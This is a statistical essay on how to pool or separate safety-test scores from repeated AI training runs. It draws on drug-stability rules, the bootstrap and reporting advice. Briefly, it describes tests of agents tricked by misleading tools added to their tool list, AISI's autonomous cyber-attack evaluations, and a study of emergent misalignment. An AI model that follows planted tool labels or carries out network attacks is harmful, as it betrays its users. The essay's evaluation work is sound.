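The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two checkpoints of one model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10.

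Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37. Pooling whenever a test finds no significant difference would give 9 of 20, or 45%, which is probably not the true success rate of either checkpoint. The two have different weights, and the newer one also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the older one could not complete. AISI cites the newer checkpoint as an example of how later versions of a model can change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

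The test had little chance of detecting the difference. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts per checkpoint gives a significant result about 12% of the time. Since the first checkpoint succeeded 3 times in 10, the second would have had to succeed 9 times in 10 for a significant result. Detecting a gap this large with reasonable probability would take 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one.

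The test conditions look the same, as far as AISI describes them. Both checkpoints had ten attempts and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). AISI does not state in either report whether the agent software or the version of the simulated network stayed the same. A change in either could explain part of the improvement, which would be another reason not to pool the scores.

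Counting only finished attacks also discards information. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an attempt gets credit for partial progress. The older checkpoint completed 22 steps on average. Comparing steps or milestones would probably be more sensitive than comparing 3 finished attacks with 6.

### Testing first and pooling afterwards

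The usual procedure is to test whether the runs share one failure rate, then pool their scores if the result is not significant and keep them separate if it is. The statistician T. A. Bancroft showed in 1944 that a preliminary test of this kind can bias the estimate that follows it.

Suppose a developer releases run A, which has a true failure rate of 5%, and has also trained run B, with a true rate of 3%. Each gets 400 requests. If $D$ is the observed rate of A minus that of B, the developer's estimate for A is

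$$\hat\theta_A=\hat p_A-\frac{D}{2}\times\begin{cases}1&\text{if the test finds no difference}\\0&\text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

At the 5% level, the test finds no difference about 70% of the time, and the developer then reports 3.9% on average. The other 30% of the time, the developer reports run A's rate. That rate averages 6.0% in these cases because the test finds a difference mainly when A happened to do badly or B happened to do well. The overall average is about 4.5%, half a point too low.

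The bias disappears if the runs have equal rates, and it is small if the rates differ so much that the test nearly always rejects. It is worst for moderate differences, which a developer with 400 requests per run can't reliably detect.

For a claim about the recipe, pooling doesn't bias the estimate, because the average of equally long tests is the same whether or not the developer pools. The test for a difference only affects which error bar is reported. Under the normal approximation, the average is independent of the spread, so three similar scores don't indicate an accurate average. In the example with a 1-point spread, the pooled interval contains the recipe's average 82% of the time after a pass, the same as without a test. If the developer uses a proper, wider interval whenever the test rejects, overall coverage rises to 87% at the 5% level and 91% at the 25% level, still below 95%.

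Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) decided against pooling three training seeds in *Phantom Gains*. They compared two methods of teaching a language model mathematics from its own answers. One keeps the answers that match the official solution, and the other keeps those that match the majority of the model's attempts. For each seed, they counted the problems the model newly learned to solve and those it lost. The first seed showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.406). Adding up the counts from the other two gave p = 0.0076, but the researchers rejected pooling: "Pooling seeds as a fixed effect is not defensible with three of them."

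With their counts, the decision to pool depends on the significance threshold. For the majority method, lost problems made up 11 of 31 changes with the first seed, 29 of 48 with the second and 24 of 42 with the third. A chi-square test on these three shares gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is rough because all three seeds used the same 175 problems. A developer testing at the 25% level would not pool the seeds, but one testing at the 5% level would, even though the first run gained nearly twice as many problems as it lost and the other two lost more than they gained.

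Elsewhere in the same study, Xu and colleagues did pool eleven evaluations, with good reason. All eleven tested the same untrained model, so it was plausible before any test that each problem had the same success rate in every evaluation. Their check for extra variance was also precise, with 500 degrees of freedom. The variance was 0.966 times what a binomial distribution predicts, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.10. With three runs and two degrees of freedom, an observed ratio of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval of 0.27 to 39.

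### The rule for batches of medicine

Drug manufacturers face a similar problem when they estimate shelf life. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) contains the rule adopted by ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation. A manufacturer stores at least three batches, measures the drug content over time and fits a line. The shelf life ends where the 95% confidence limit for the mean crosses the acceptance limit. Pooling the batches narrows the confidence interval and usually gives a longer shelf life, so manufacturers have an incentive to pool.

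Before pooling, the manufacturer tests whether the batches' lines have the same slope and then whether they have the same starting value. Both tests use a significance level of 0.25, which FDA justifies by the low power of small studies. If either test finds a difference, the shortest shelf life estimated for any batch applies to all of them. The manufacturer can skip the tests if each batch supports the proposed shelf life on its own.

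According to *Pooling Data for Stability Studies* (Ruberg and Stegeman, 1991), the 0.25 level comes from a later paper by Bancroft, published in 1964. Ruberg and Stegeman propose fixing the power of the test instead. For three runs with a 1-point spread and 400 requests each, 80% power would require a significance level of about 62%, so the developer would refuse to pool homogeneous runs more often than not.

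Altan, Manola and other statisticians at the drug company Janssen disagree with the whole approach in *Perspectives on Pooling as Described in the ICH Q1E Guidance* (2013). They call it unrealistic to assume that batches start out identical, because weighing and blending always introduce small differences. They also point out that the rule discourages precise measurement. A manufacturer with a better instrument detects smaller differences between batches and so loses the right to pool. AI developers would face the same incentive, since a short safety test is more likely to permit pooling than a long one.

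However, they think pooling is usually reasonable for slopes. They reviewed 33 stability studies and found that only 13% of the p-values from tests for different slopes were below 0.25, when chance alone would produce about 25%. No single study with three batches could have shown this. A developer could build up a similar record by testing several runs of each recipe over the years. So far, developers have less reason to expect equality than Janssen had, because the failure rates of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

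The 0.25 level carries over quite well to training runs, because they are also few and the developer also benefits from pooling. Taking the worst batch when the test rejects is also a sensible precaution. In the invented example, the p-value is 0.0003, so the developer would have to quote run 4's rate for every run. If the developer had set a limit of 12% in advance, each of the five runs would meet it on its own, and the developer would not need to decide whether to pool them.

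But a medicine reaches patients in many batches, while the users of an AI model usually all get the model from one training run. A shelf life is a claim about the manufacturing process because it has to hold for future batches, and one of those could be worse than the worst of three existing batches. A developer who wants a score for the released model can test that model directly. The analogy also fails if the runs aren't separate draws. Altan and colleagues describe a study with nine batches of tablets made from only three batches of the active ingredient, much like nine post-training runs from three base models. Testing the nine as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

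ICH has since adopted a new guideline, Q1, in final form, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*. *ICH: New Guideline for Stabilities* (2025) describes the draft of Q1, which was meant to merge and replace Q1E and related guidelines.

### Showing that runs are close enough

Unlike a test for a difference, an equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the runs differ by at least some margin $\Delta$. A developer who rejects that hypothesis has positive evidence that the runs differ by less than $\Delta$. The FDA allows this approach for drug batches if the manufacturer defines and justifies the acceptable difference in advance.

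For two runs, the developer can calculate a 90% interval for the difference between their failure rates and check whether it lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. With 400 requests per run and a failure rate of 3.75%, that interval extends about 2.2 points in each direction, so the test could not show that two runs with identical scores are within 2 points of each other. For a margin of 1 point, the developer would need about 6,200 requests per run to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the true failure rates are equal.

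With more than two runs, the developer can test whether the between-run standard deviation is smaller than $\Delta$. The runs pass if the chi-square statistic is unusually small:

$$X^2<\left(1+\frac{\Delta^2}{s^2}\right)q$$

Here $q$ is the 5th percentile of the chi-square distribution, which is 0.103 for three runs. With 400 requests and a margin of 1 point, the threshold is 0.22. With three perfectly homogeneous runs, the test statistic would fall below this threshold only 10% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 26 runs.

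More responses can't make up for too few runs. Suppose the true standard deviation between runs is half a point, well within the 1-point margin. Three runs would still pass the test at most 19% of the time, however many responses the developer collects, because three values close together are only weak evidence that the next one will be close too. From runs 1 to 3 of the invented example, the developer could rule out only a standard deviation above about 2.1 points, which is nearly as large as the runs' average failure rate of 2.5%.

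Altan and colleagues doubt that equivalence tests help, because stability studies are too small for them and nobody knows what margin would be appropriate. For a safety score, the margin could come from the decision that depends on the score. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails on less than 5% of requests, and the recipe averages 2.5%. If true failure rates are roughly normally distributed across runs, a standard deviation of 1.1 points keeps about 99% of runs below the limit, so $\Delta=1.1$ would be defensible. This margin would not be defensible for a recipe that occasionally produces a very bad run, because the normal distribution would badly understate how often a run exceeds the limit.

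The acceptable margin also depends on how many people are affected. If a million harmful requests reach a model each month, a failure rate one percentage point higher means 10,000 more unsafe responses. A margin of 1 point may be acceptable for mildly offensive text but not for help with a weapon, where a typical failure rate might be 0.1% and a rise of 1 point would multiply it by eleven. For rare and serious failures, a ratio is probably a better margin than a difference. The developer shouldn't derive the margin from the test's noise, because a shorter, noisier test would then justify a wider margin.

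If the runs fail an equivalence test, the developer can still report how large a difference remains possible. Xu and colleagues did this after three measurements of the change in a model's refusals gave −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. They concluded that any change was smaller than about eleven points, and explicitly did not conclude that there was none. Combining several failed tests in the hope of passing is harder to defend. Lecture slides by BEBAC (2026) explain that, in trials comparing two versions of a medicine, ICH does not accept a pool of only failed studies. ICH also rules out pooling studies with different conditions, such as fasting and fed patients.

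### The case for pooling anyway

Requiring proof of equivalence would mean almost never pooling, and there is a reasonable argument against being that strict. An error bar based on only three scores is very imprecise. In the earlier example with a 1-point spread, a 95% interval based only on the differences between the three runs would extend about 3 points in each direction on average, compared with 1.1 for the pooled interval. An interval that wide is of little use for a failure rate of 3.75%.

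Pooling can also be right when the runs do differ. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the failure rate of one released run and can use either its own score or the average of all $k$ runs. The run's own score has an expected squared error of $s^2$, and the average has one of

$$\tau^2\left(1-\frac1k\right)+\frac{s^2}{k}$$

The average is better whenever $\tau$ is smaller than $s$, for any number of runs. With 400 requests and a failure rate of 3.75%, this condition holds when the between-run standard deviation is below 0.95 points. A developer who can justify such a small spread from earlier recipes has a good argument for pooling, even if the runs are not exactly equal.

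But this argument depends on knowing $\tau$, and a preliminary test is a poor way to learn it. When $\tau$ equals $s$, the chi-square test on three runs rejects only 22% of the time at the 5% level and 50% of the time at the 25% level. Squared error also penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, while a safety team will usually worry more about missing a bad run. A partial-pooling model avoids having to choose between pooling the runs completely and keeping them separate. Altan and colleagues recommend a related model for drug batches, even when there are few batches.

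Pooling also makes selective reporting harder, because a developer who always publishes the average of all five runs can't show only run 1's score of 2%. Publishing the five scores next to the average prevents this just as well, and it lets readers see run 4's score.

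## What should be reported when runs differ?

The five scores in the invented example range from 2% to 7.5%, and chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. If the developer summarises them as "3.75%, from 2,000 responses", the result will seem more certain than it is. Listing only the five percentages would leave readers to work out what the next run might score and how much of run 4's score was bad luck.

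### What 2,000 responses from five runs are worth

If the developer treats the 2,000 responses as independent trials, the pooled rate has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points and a 95% interval of 2.9% to 4.6%.

Now suppose the developer treats each run as one observation. The five scores have a mean of 3.75% and a standard deviation of 2.19 points, so the standard error of the mean is 2.19/√5, or 0.98 points. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction (from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 1.0% to 6.5%, more than three times as wide.

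The intervals differ because responses from one run share that run's failure rate. With $k$ runs, $n$ requests per run, an average rate $\mu$ and a between-run variance $\tau^2$, any two verdicts on the same run have a covariance of $\tau^2$. Each run has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of verdicts, so the variance of the pooled rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{k\left[n\mu(1-\mu)+n(n-1)\tau^2\right]}{(kn)^2}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{kn}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

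where $\rho$ is, as in the beta-binomial model, the correlation between two verdicts on one run. Survey statisticians call the last bracket the design effect. They meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Using the earlier estimate of 0.011 for $\rho$, the design effect is about 5.3. Dividing 2,000 by it gives about 376, so the developer knows as much about the recipe's average as if 376 separate runs had each answered one request. Even an unlimited number of requests to these five runs would be worth only about 460.

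Neither interval for the average shows where one further run might land. For that the developer needs a prediction interval, which allows for the new run's own deviation as well as the uncertainty about the average. If $\bar p$ is the mean of the five scores, $S$ their standard deviation and $t$ the multiplier of 2.78, it is

$$\bar p\pm t\,S\sqrt{1+\frac1k}$$

This gives 3.75% plus or minus 6.7 points. A failure rate can't be negative, so the range for a sixth run's score on 400 requests is 0% to 10.4%.

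| What the interval is for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The average, if all 2,000 trials are independent | 2.9% to 4.6% |
| The average, with the five runs as the units | 1.0% to 6.5% |
| The score of a sixth run | 0% to 10.4% |

Adding runs makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between them. For the 25 image generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, the average FID had a 95% interval of ±0.18. Their figures imply a prediction interval of about ±0.92 for one more generator, which is five times as wide.

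### Between one rate and five

Complete pooling gives every run the same estimate, 3.75%, and separate scores ignore what the other runs show. Partial pooling gives each run an estimate between its own score and the average:

$$\tilde\theta_r=\bar p+w(\hat p_r-\bar p),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sampling variance of one run's score. With a $\tau^2$ of 3.9 and an $s^2$ of 0.90 squared percentage points, $w$ is 0.81, so each run's estimate is 81% as far from the average as its raw score.

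| Run | Own score | 95% interval from its own 400 requests | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 5.3% to 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 3.75% | 2.3% to 6.1% | 3.75% |

The beta-binomial model gives nearly the same estimates. It works as if the developer had added 91 imaginary requests, with a failure rate of 3.75%, to each run's test. Run 4 then has 33.4 failures in 491 requests, or 6.8%.

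If the true rates have this spread, a separate score is typically off by 0.95 points, a completely pooled one by 1.8 and a partially pooled one by 0.88. Partial pooling improves little on separate scores because the runs differ so much. If the true spread were only half a point, separate scores would still be off by 0.95, but partial pooling would reduce the error to 0.58, slightly below the 0.62 from complete pooling. All of this depends on a decent estimate of $\tau$.

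Five runs are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. Its 95% interval is 0.9 to 6.2 points, and the estimate for run 4 moves from 5.5% to 7.4% over that range. Run 4's estimate also depends on the sampling variance $s^2$, which the formula treats as the same for every run. But a run that fails on 7.5% of requests has noisier scores than one that fails on 3.75%. Using run 4's own sampling variance lowers its estimate to about 6.4%.

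The method makes the worst run look better, which a safety team may reasonably dislike. It also makes the best run look worse, which matters more if the developer intends to release run 1. The developer should report the raw count next to the adjusted figure, and can resolve most of the uncertainty by testing the chosen run on a few thousand new requests, which takes little compute compared with training.

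### When the runs are not normal

The t interval, the prediction interval and the shrinkage formula assume that runs are independent draws from one recipe. The two intervals also assume that run scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and five scores are too few to confirm that. One of the developer's scores is far above the other four, and it might come from the upper end of that distribution or from a different kind of run.

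For the earlier recipe, whose runs fail on either 1% or 11% of requests, the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about two-thirds of the time, mainly because many sets of five runs include no 11% run. Shrinkage from partial pooling can also move a run's estimate in the wrong direction. A run of this recipe with 30 failures in 400 requests (7.5%) is almost certainly one of the 11% runs, so its estimate should be higher than 7.5%, but partial pooling would lower it.

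Mao and colleagues saw such a split when they trained one checkpoint eight times with random rewards. Arithmetic accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 26.8 points on average, to about 40%. Four of the runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged less than 20%. The average describes neither group, and an error bar around it would hide the split, which is obvious when all eight results are reported.

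### Resampling runs and prompts

The bootstrap avoids the assumption of a normal distribution by resampling the data, as Mahmood and colleagues did with their five seeds. Sellam and colleagues adapted it to repeated training runs and called their version the Multi-Bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
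2. Separately draw as many test prompts as there are, also with replacement.
3. Compute every drawn run's score on the drawn prompts and average the scores.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages around the original one estimates the error of the original.

When all runs answer the same requests, it is necessary to draw both runs and requests at random, because an unusually hard set of requests raises every run's score and doesn't show up in the differences between runs. In the version of the invented example where the five runs share 400 requests, the standard error is 0.74 points based only on the choice of requests, 0.98 based only on the spread of the runs, and about 1.19 with both. If each run has its own requests, the differences between runs already include the error from the choice of requests, so drawing runs is enough.

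Sellam and colleagues showed that evidence for a difference between training methods can look too strong when researchers resample only the runs or only the test items. To weaken BERT's association of jobs with gender, they used training text with the pronouns swapped, either in a short extra stage added to a finished model or from the start of training. Over 25 runs of each method, the bias score was 0.256 with the extra stage and 0.192 with full retraining. The p-value for full retraining's advantage was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

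The method can also compare a model before and after a change, by drawing the same runs and prompts for both versions. The bias scores of the original 25 models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, but the extra stage lowered the average by 0.162, and this drop was detectable (p = 0.001) because each model was compared with itself. A developer can test a safety fix the same way by applying it to several existing runs.

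Sellam and colleagues' proof that the bootstrap works assumes many runs and many prompts, but safety tests usually have enough prompts and too few runs. Resampling the five scores in the invented example gives a 95% interval of 2.4% to 5.7%, much narrower than the t interval of 1.0% to 6.5%. A third of the resamples leave out run 4, and none can contain a run worse than 7.5%. For roughly normal scores, the bootstrap interval is typically about 63% as wide as the t interval with five runs and 93% as wide with 25.

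When several post-training runs come from each pretraining run, Sellam and colleagues average the post-training runs first and resample only the pretraining runs. A developer with a single base model has only one pretraining run to resample, so the bootstrap would show no variation due to pretraining.

### More runs or more prompts?

To a close approximation, the variance of the recipe's estimated average is

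$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{kn}$$

Adding requests reduces only the second term, and adding runs reduces both. For the invented recipe the standard errors are:

| Runs | Requests per run | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.61 |

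Spreading the original 2,000 requests over ten runs improves the estimate more than making ten times as many requests without adding runs. The two terms are equal when $n=\mu(1-\mu)/\tau^2$, which is about 92 requests per run here. Far beyond that number, differences between runs account for nearly all of the remaining error. If the runs differed by only 0.3 points, the terms would be equal at about 4,000 requests, and longer tests would be worthwhile.

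Runs are also much more expensive than requests. If one run costs $C$ times as much as one tested response, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

$$n=\sqrt{C\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2}}$$

requests per run. If $C$ is 100,000, that is about 3,000. It makes sense for a developer to test each expensive run thoroughly, but the error bar must still reflect how few runs there are.

All of this applies to claims about the training recipe. A claim about one released model does not depend on $\tau$, and the developer can strengthen the evidence for it by sending that model more requests.

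### No failures in any run

Suppose five runs each answer 600 requests about weapons and none gives an unsafe response. Pooling gives 0 failures in 3,000. If the true rate were above 0.1%, zero failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer might report a failure rate below 0.1%.

That figure requires all five runs to have the same failure rate, and with no failures the developer can't test whether they do. Suppose some runs of the recipe are bad and fail on 1% of such requests. A test with 600 requests would catch at least one failure in a bad run 99.8% of the time, so these five are almost certainly good. But if a share $q$ of all runs is bad, the chance that five in a row are good is $(1-q)^5$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 45%. The recipe's average failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.45%, more than four times the pooled limit. If bad runs fail on 5%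 of requests, the average could exceed 2%.

Testing each run on 6,000 requests would lower the pooled upper limit on the failure rate to 0.01%, but the upper limit on the share of bad runs would stay at 45%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten is bad, the developer needs 29 clean runs with no bad ones among them. To show that fewer than one in twenty is bad, the developer needs 59.

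If the developer releases one of the five runs, that model's 600 responses without a failure support an upper limit of 0.5% on its failure rate. The other four runs can lower this limit only if the developer has some reason besides these results to think the runs are alike. The developer should report "no failures in 600 requests for this model, and none in four other runs tested the same way" rather than "below 0.1%", which assumes that the runs are alike.

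### The worst run

A recipe can have an acceptable average and still produce a run that nobody should release. For this reason a report on the five runs should give run 4's score as well as the mean. But the highest score depends on how many runs the developer trained. If scores are roughly normal, the highest one is on average:

| Number of runs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs have a true rate of 3.75% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
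| True rates have a standard deviation of 2 points | 6.3% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Even when runs differ only by chance, one will score worst, and its score tends to be worse the more runs there are. If recipes are judged by their worst runs, one trained twenty times will tend to look more dangerous than an equally safe one trained five times. Anyone who compares recipes this way should use the same number of runs for each, and anyone who reports a worst run should say how many runs there were.

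The same applies to the best run. Mao and colleagues plot the highest final accuracy at each checkpoint, from four runs with rewards for correct answers and eight with random rewards. Even if the rewards made no difference, the best of eight runs would beat the best of four by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. The unequal number of runs therefore favours the random rewards, but late in pretraining their average gain was 4.3 points, against 79.5 for correct-answer rewards, so it doesn't explain that result.

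The worst run can also be used to predict the next one. If six runs are exchangeable and no scores tie, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth has a 1 in 6 chance of doing worse than all of the first five. The developer can therefore report 7.5%, the worst of the five scores, as an upper bound for a further run with about 83% confidence. The 83% is the probability, before any results are seen, that the sixth run will do no worse than the worst of the first five, and it doesn't depend on a normal distribution. Reaching 95% would take 19 runs instead of five. Unlike the normal prediction interval, this method doesn't show how bad the sixth run might be if it exceeds the bound.

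### Where complete pooling is right

Some lists of seeds involve only one model. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested how AI agents choose among external tools, such as calendars and databases, when other people can add misleading tools to the list. For example, an added tool might be labelled "[official]" but do nothing. In each trial, the researchers sampled a user's request and ten rounds of added tools, and counted a success only if the model chose a suitable tool in every round.

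The 1,000 pooled trials came from five seeds, with 200 trials each. The seeds determined the requests, their wording, the added tools and the model's random choices, but the tested model's weights stayed the same. Each trial started afresh, and nothing carried over between seeds. The trials are therefore independent draws with the same success probability, so the seed labels can be ignored and an ordinary binomial interval is correct.

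In the test with misleading labels, a Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded in 13%, 18%, 18%, 20% and 21% of trials under the five seeds. The standard deviation is 3.1 points, compared with about 2.7 expected from 200 independent trials per seed. Pooling gives a success rate of 18% with an upper 95% limit of 20%. In two of the other tests, the five estimates were within three points of one another, which is closer than independent trials would usually produce, so they show no sign of extra variation. But the case for pooling comes mainly from how the researchers generated the trials.

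The 20% limit applies only to this model with these kinds of added tools. If Meta trained another model with the same Llama recipe, that model would need its own test. Pooling also doesn't correct errors in judging. Yeon and colleagues compared 200 verdicts with human labels and found 93% agreement. Correcting the mistakes they found could move the limit by up to five points in the hardest tests, which is more than the two-point gap between the estimate and the limit.

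### What if there is only one full run?

A frontier developer may object that this advice is too expensive to follow, and that nobody will pretrain a frontier model five times to get a better error bar. Each of Sellam and colleagues' copies of BERT took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is much smaller than current frontier models.

This is not a problem for the released model, because the developer already has the only run that matters. But the objection is serious for claims about the recipe, such as the claim that a new training method makes models safer, or that a test of this year's model shows what next year's will do. Several cheaper substitutes for full runs exist, but none is as good.

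The most direct option is to repeat only the post-training. If the developer will build later versions on the same base model, this measures the variation that matters, and the recipe claim should be limited to that base. It is a much weaker substitute for new pretraining runs, since in Chang and colleagues' models it would capture only a little over a third of the run-to-run variance. A developer could compensate by multiplying the standard deviation between post-training runs by about 1.6, which would raise the 2 points in the invented example to 3.2. That factor is uncertain and comes from small models post-trained in one way. No such correction is possible for finding weak points, because models from one base fail on nearly the same prompts.

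A developer can afford to train several small models, including pretraining. Chang and colleagues found that runs had different profiles at all three sizes they tested, but this result doesn't cover overall rates. Suppose small models fail on 10% of requests with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the large model fails on 1%. The developer could assume that the large model has the same standard deviation, 3 points, or the same ratio of standard deviation to failure rate, which gives 0.3 points. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them. I would trust small models to show that runs differ, but I would put much less trust in their estimate of the size of the difference.

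The developer can also estimate the variance between seeds from comparable runs. Nadaf (2026) did this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of how training a model on bad advice about one topic makes it misbehave on others. One experiment compared fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, some with two or three training seeds and others with only one. Resampling the test prompts couldn't show how much a retrained version would differ, so Nadaf pooled the variance between seeds from the versions with more than one seed and applied it to the rest. The reasoning was that a version with one seed would vary as much between seeds as the others.

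The assumption behind the borrowed standard deviation is plausible here, since the versions shared a base model and a training method. The borrowed value was also small, about 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with a measured effect of 12.6 nats and an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. Most of that interval's width comes from the choice of prompts, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the borrowed value. It would be riskier to borrow from another company's training recipe, or from a few runs that happened not to include a bad one.

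Suppose the developer in the invented example had results only for run 5, with 15 unsafe responses in 400, and borrowed a $\tau$ of 2 points. The interval for run 5 itself would still be 2.3% to 6.1%. The standard error for the recipe's average would be $\sqrt{0.90+2^2}$, or 2.2 points, and the upper limit would be about 8%. With a $\tau$ of 1 point the limit would be 6.5%, and with 4 points it would be 12%. Publishing all three limits shows readers how much the claim depends on the borrowed $\tau$. If the developer can't defend any value for $\tau$, it should make no numerical claim about the recipe.

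### What to put in the report

For a claim about the released model, the report should identify the run and checkpoint and give that model's own count. If the developer releases run 4, that is 30 unsafe responses in 400 requests, or 7.5%, with an interval of 5.3% to 10.5%. The report should also describe the judge and any active safeguards, and say whether the developer chose this run after seeing its score. If it did, the main figure should come from a fresh test. The other runs' scores are useful background. A partially pooled estimate can appear beside the raw score, with the value of $\tau$ used to compute it, but the average of the five runs should not replace either.

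For the recipe claim, the developer should report which stages it repeated, how many base models and runs it used, and any runs it left out, with the reason. With five runs, it can list every score. In the example, the developer could write: "Five post-training runs from one base model scored 2.0%, 3.0%, 2.5%, 7.5% and 3.75% on 400 requests each. The mean is 3.75% (95% interval 1.0% to 6.5%, with runs as the units), and a further run could plausibly score as high as 10%." It should add that the interval and the 10% figure both assume roughly normal scores and exclude variation from pretraining. If there were no failures, it should give the number of clean runs as well as the number of clean responses.

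It also helps to publish each verdict, labelled by run and prompt, so others can redo the calculation with different assumptions. Chang and colleagues released the verdicts and weights for all the models they post-trained.
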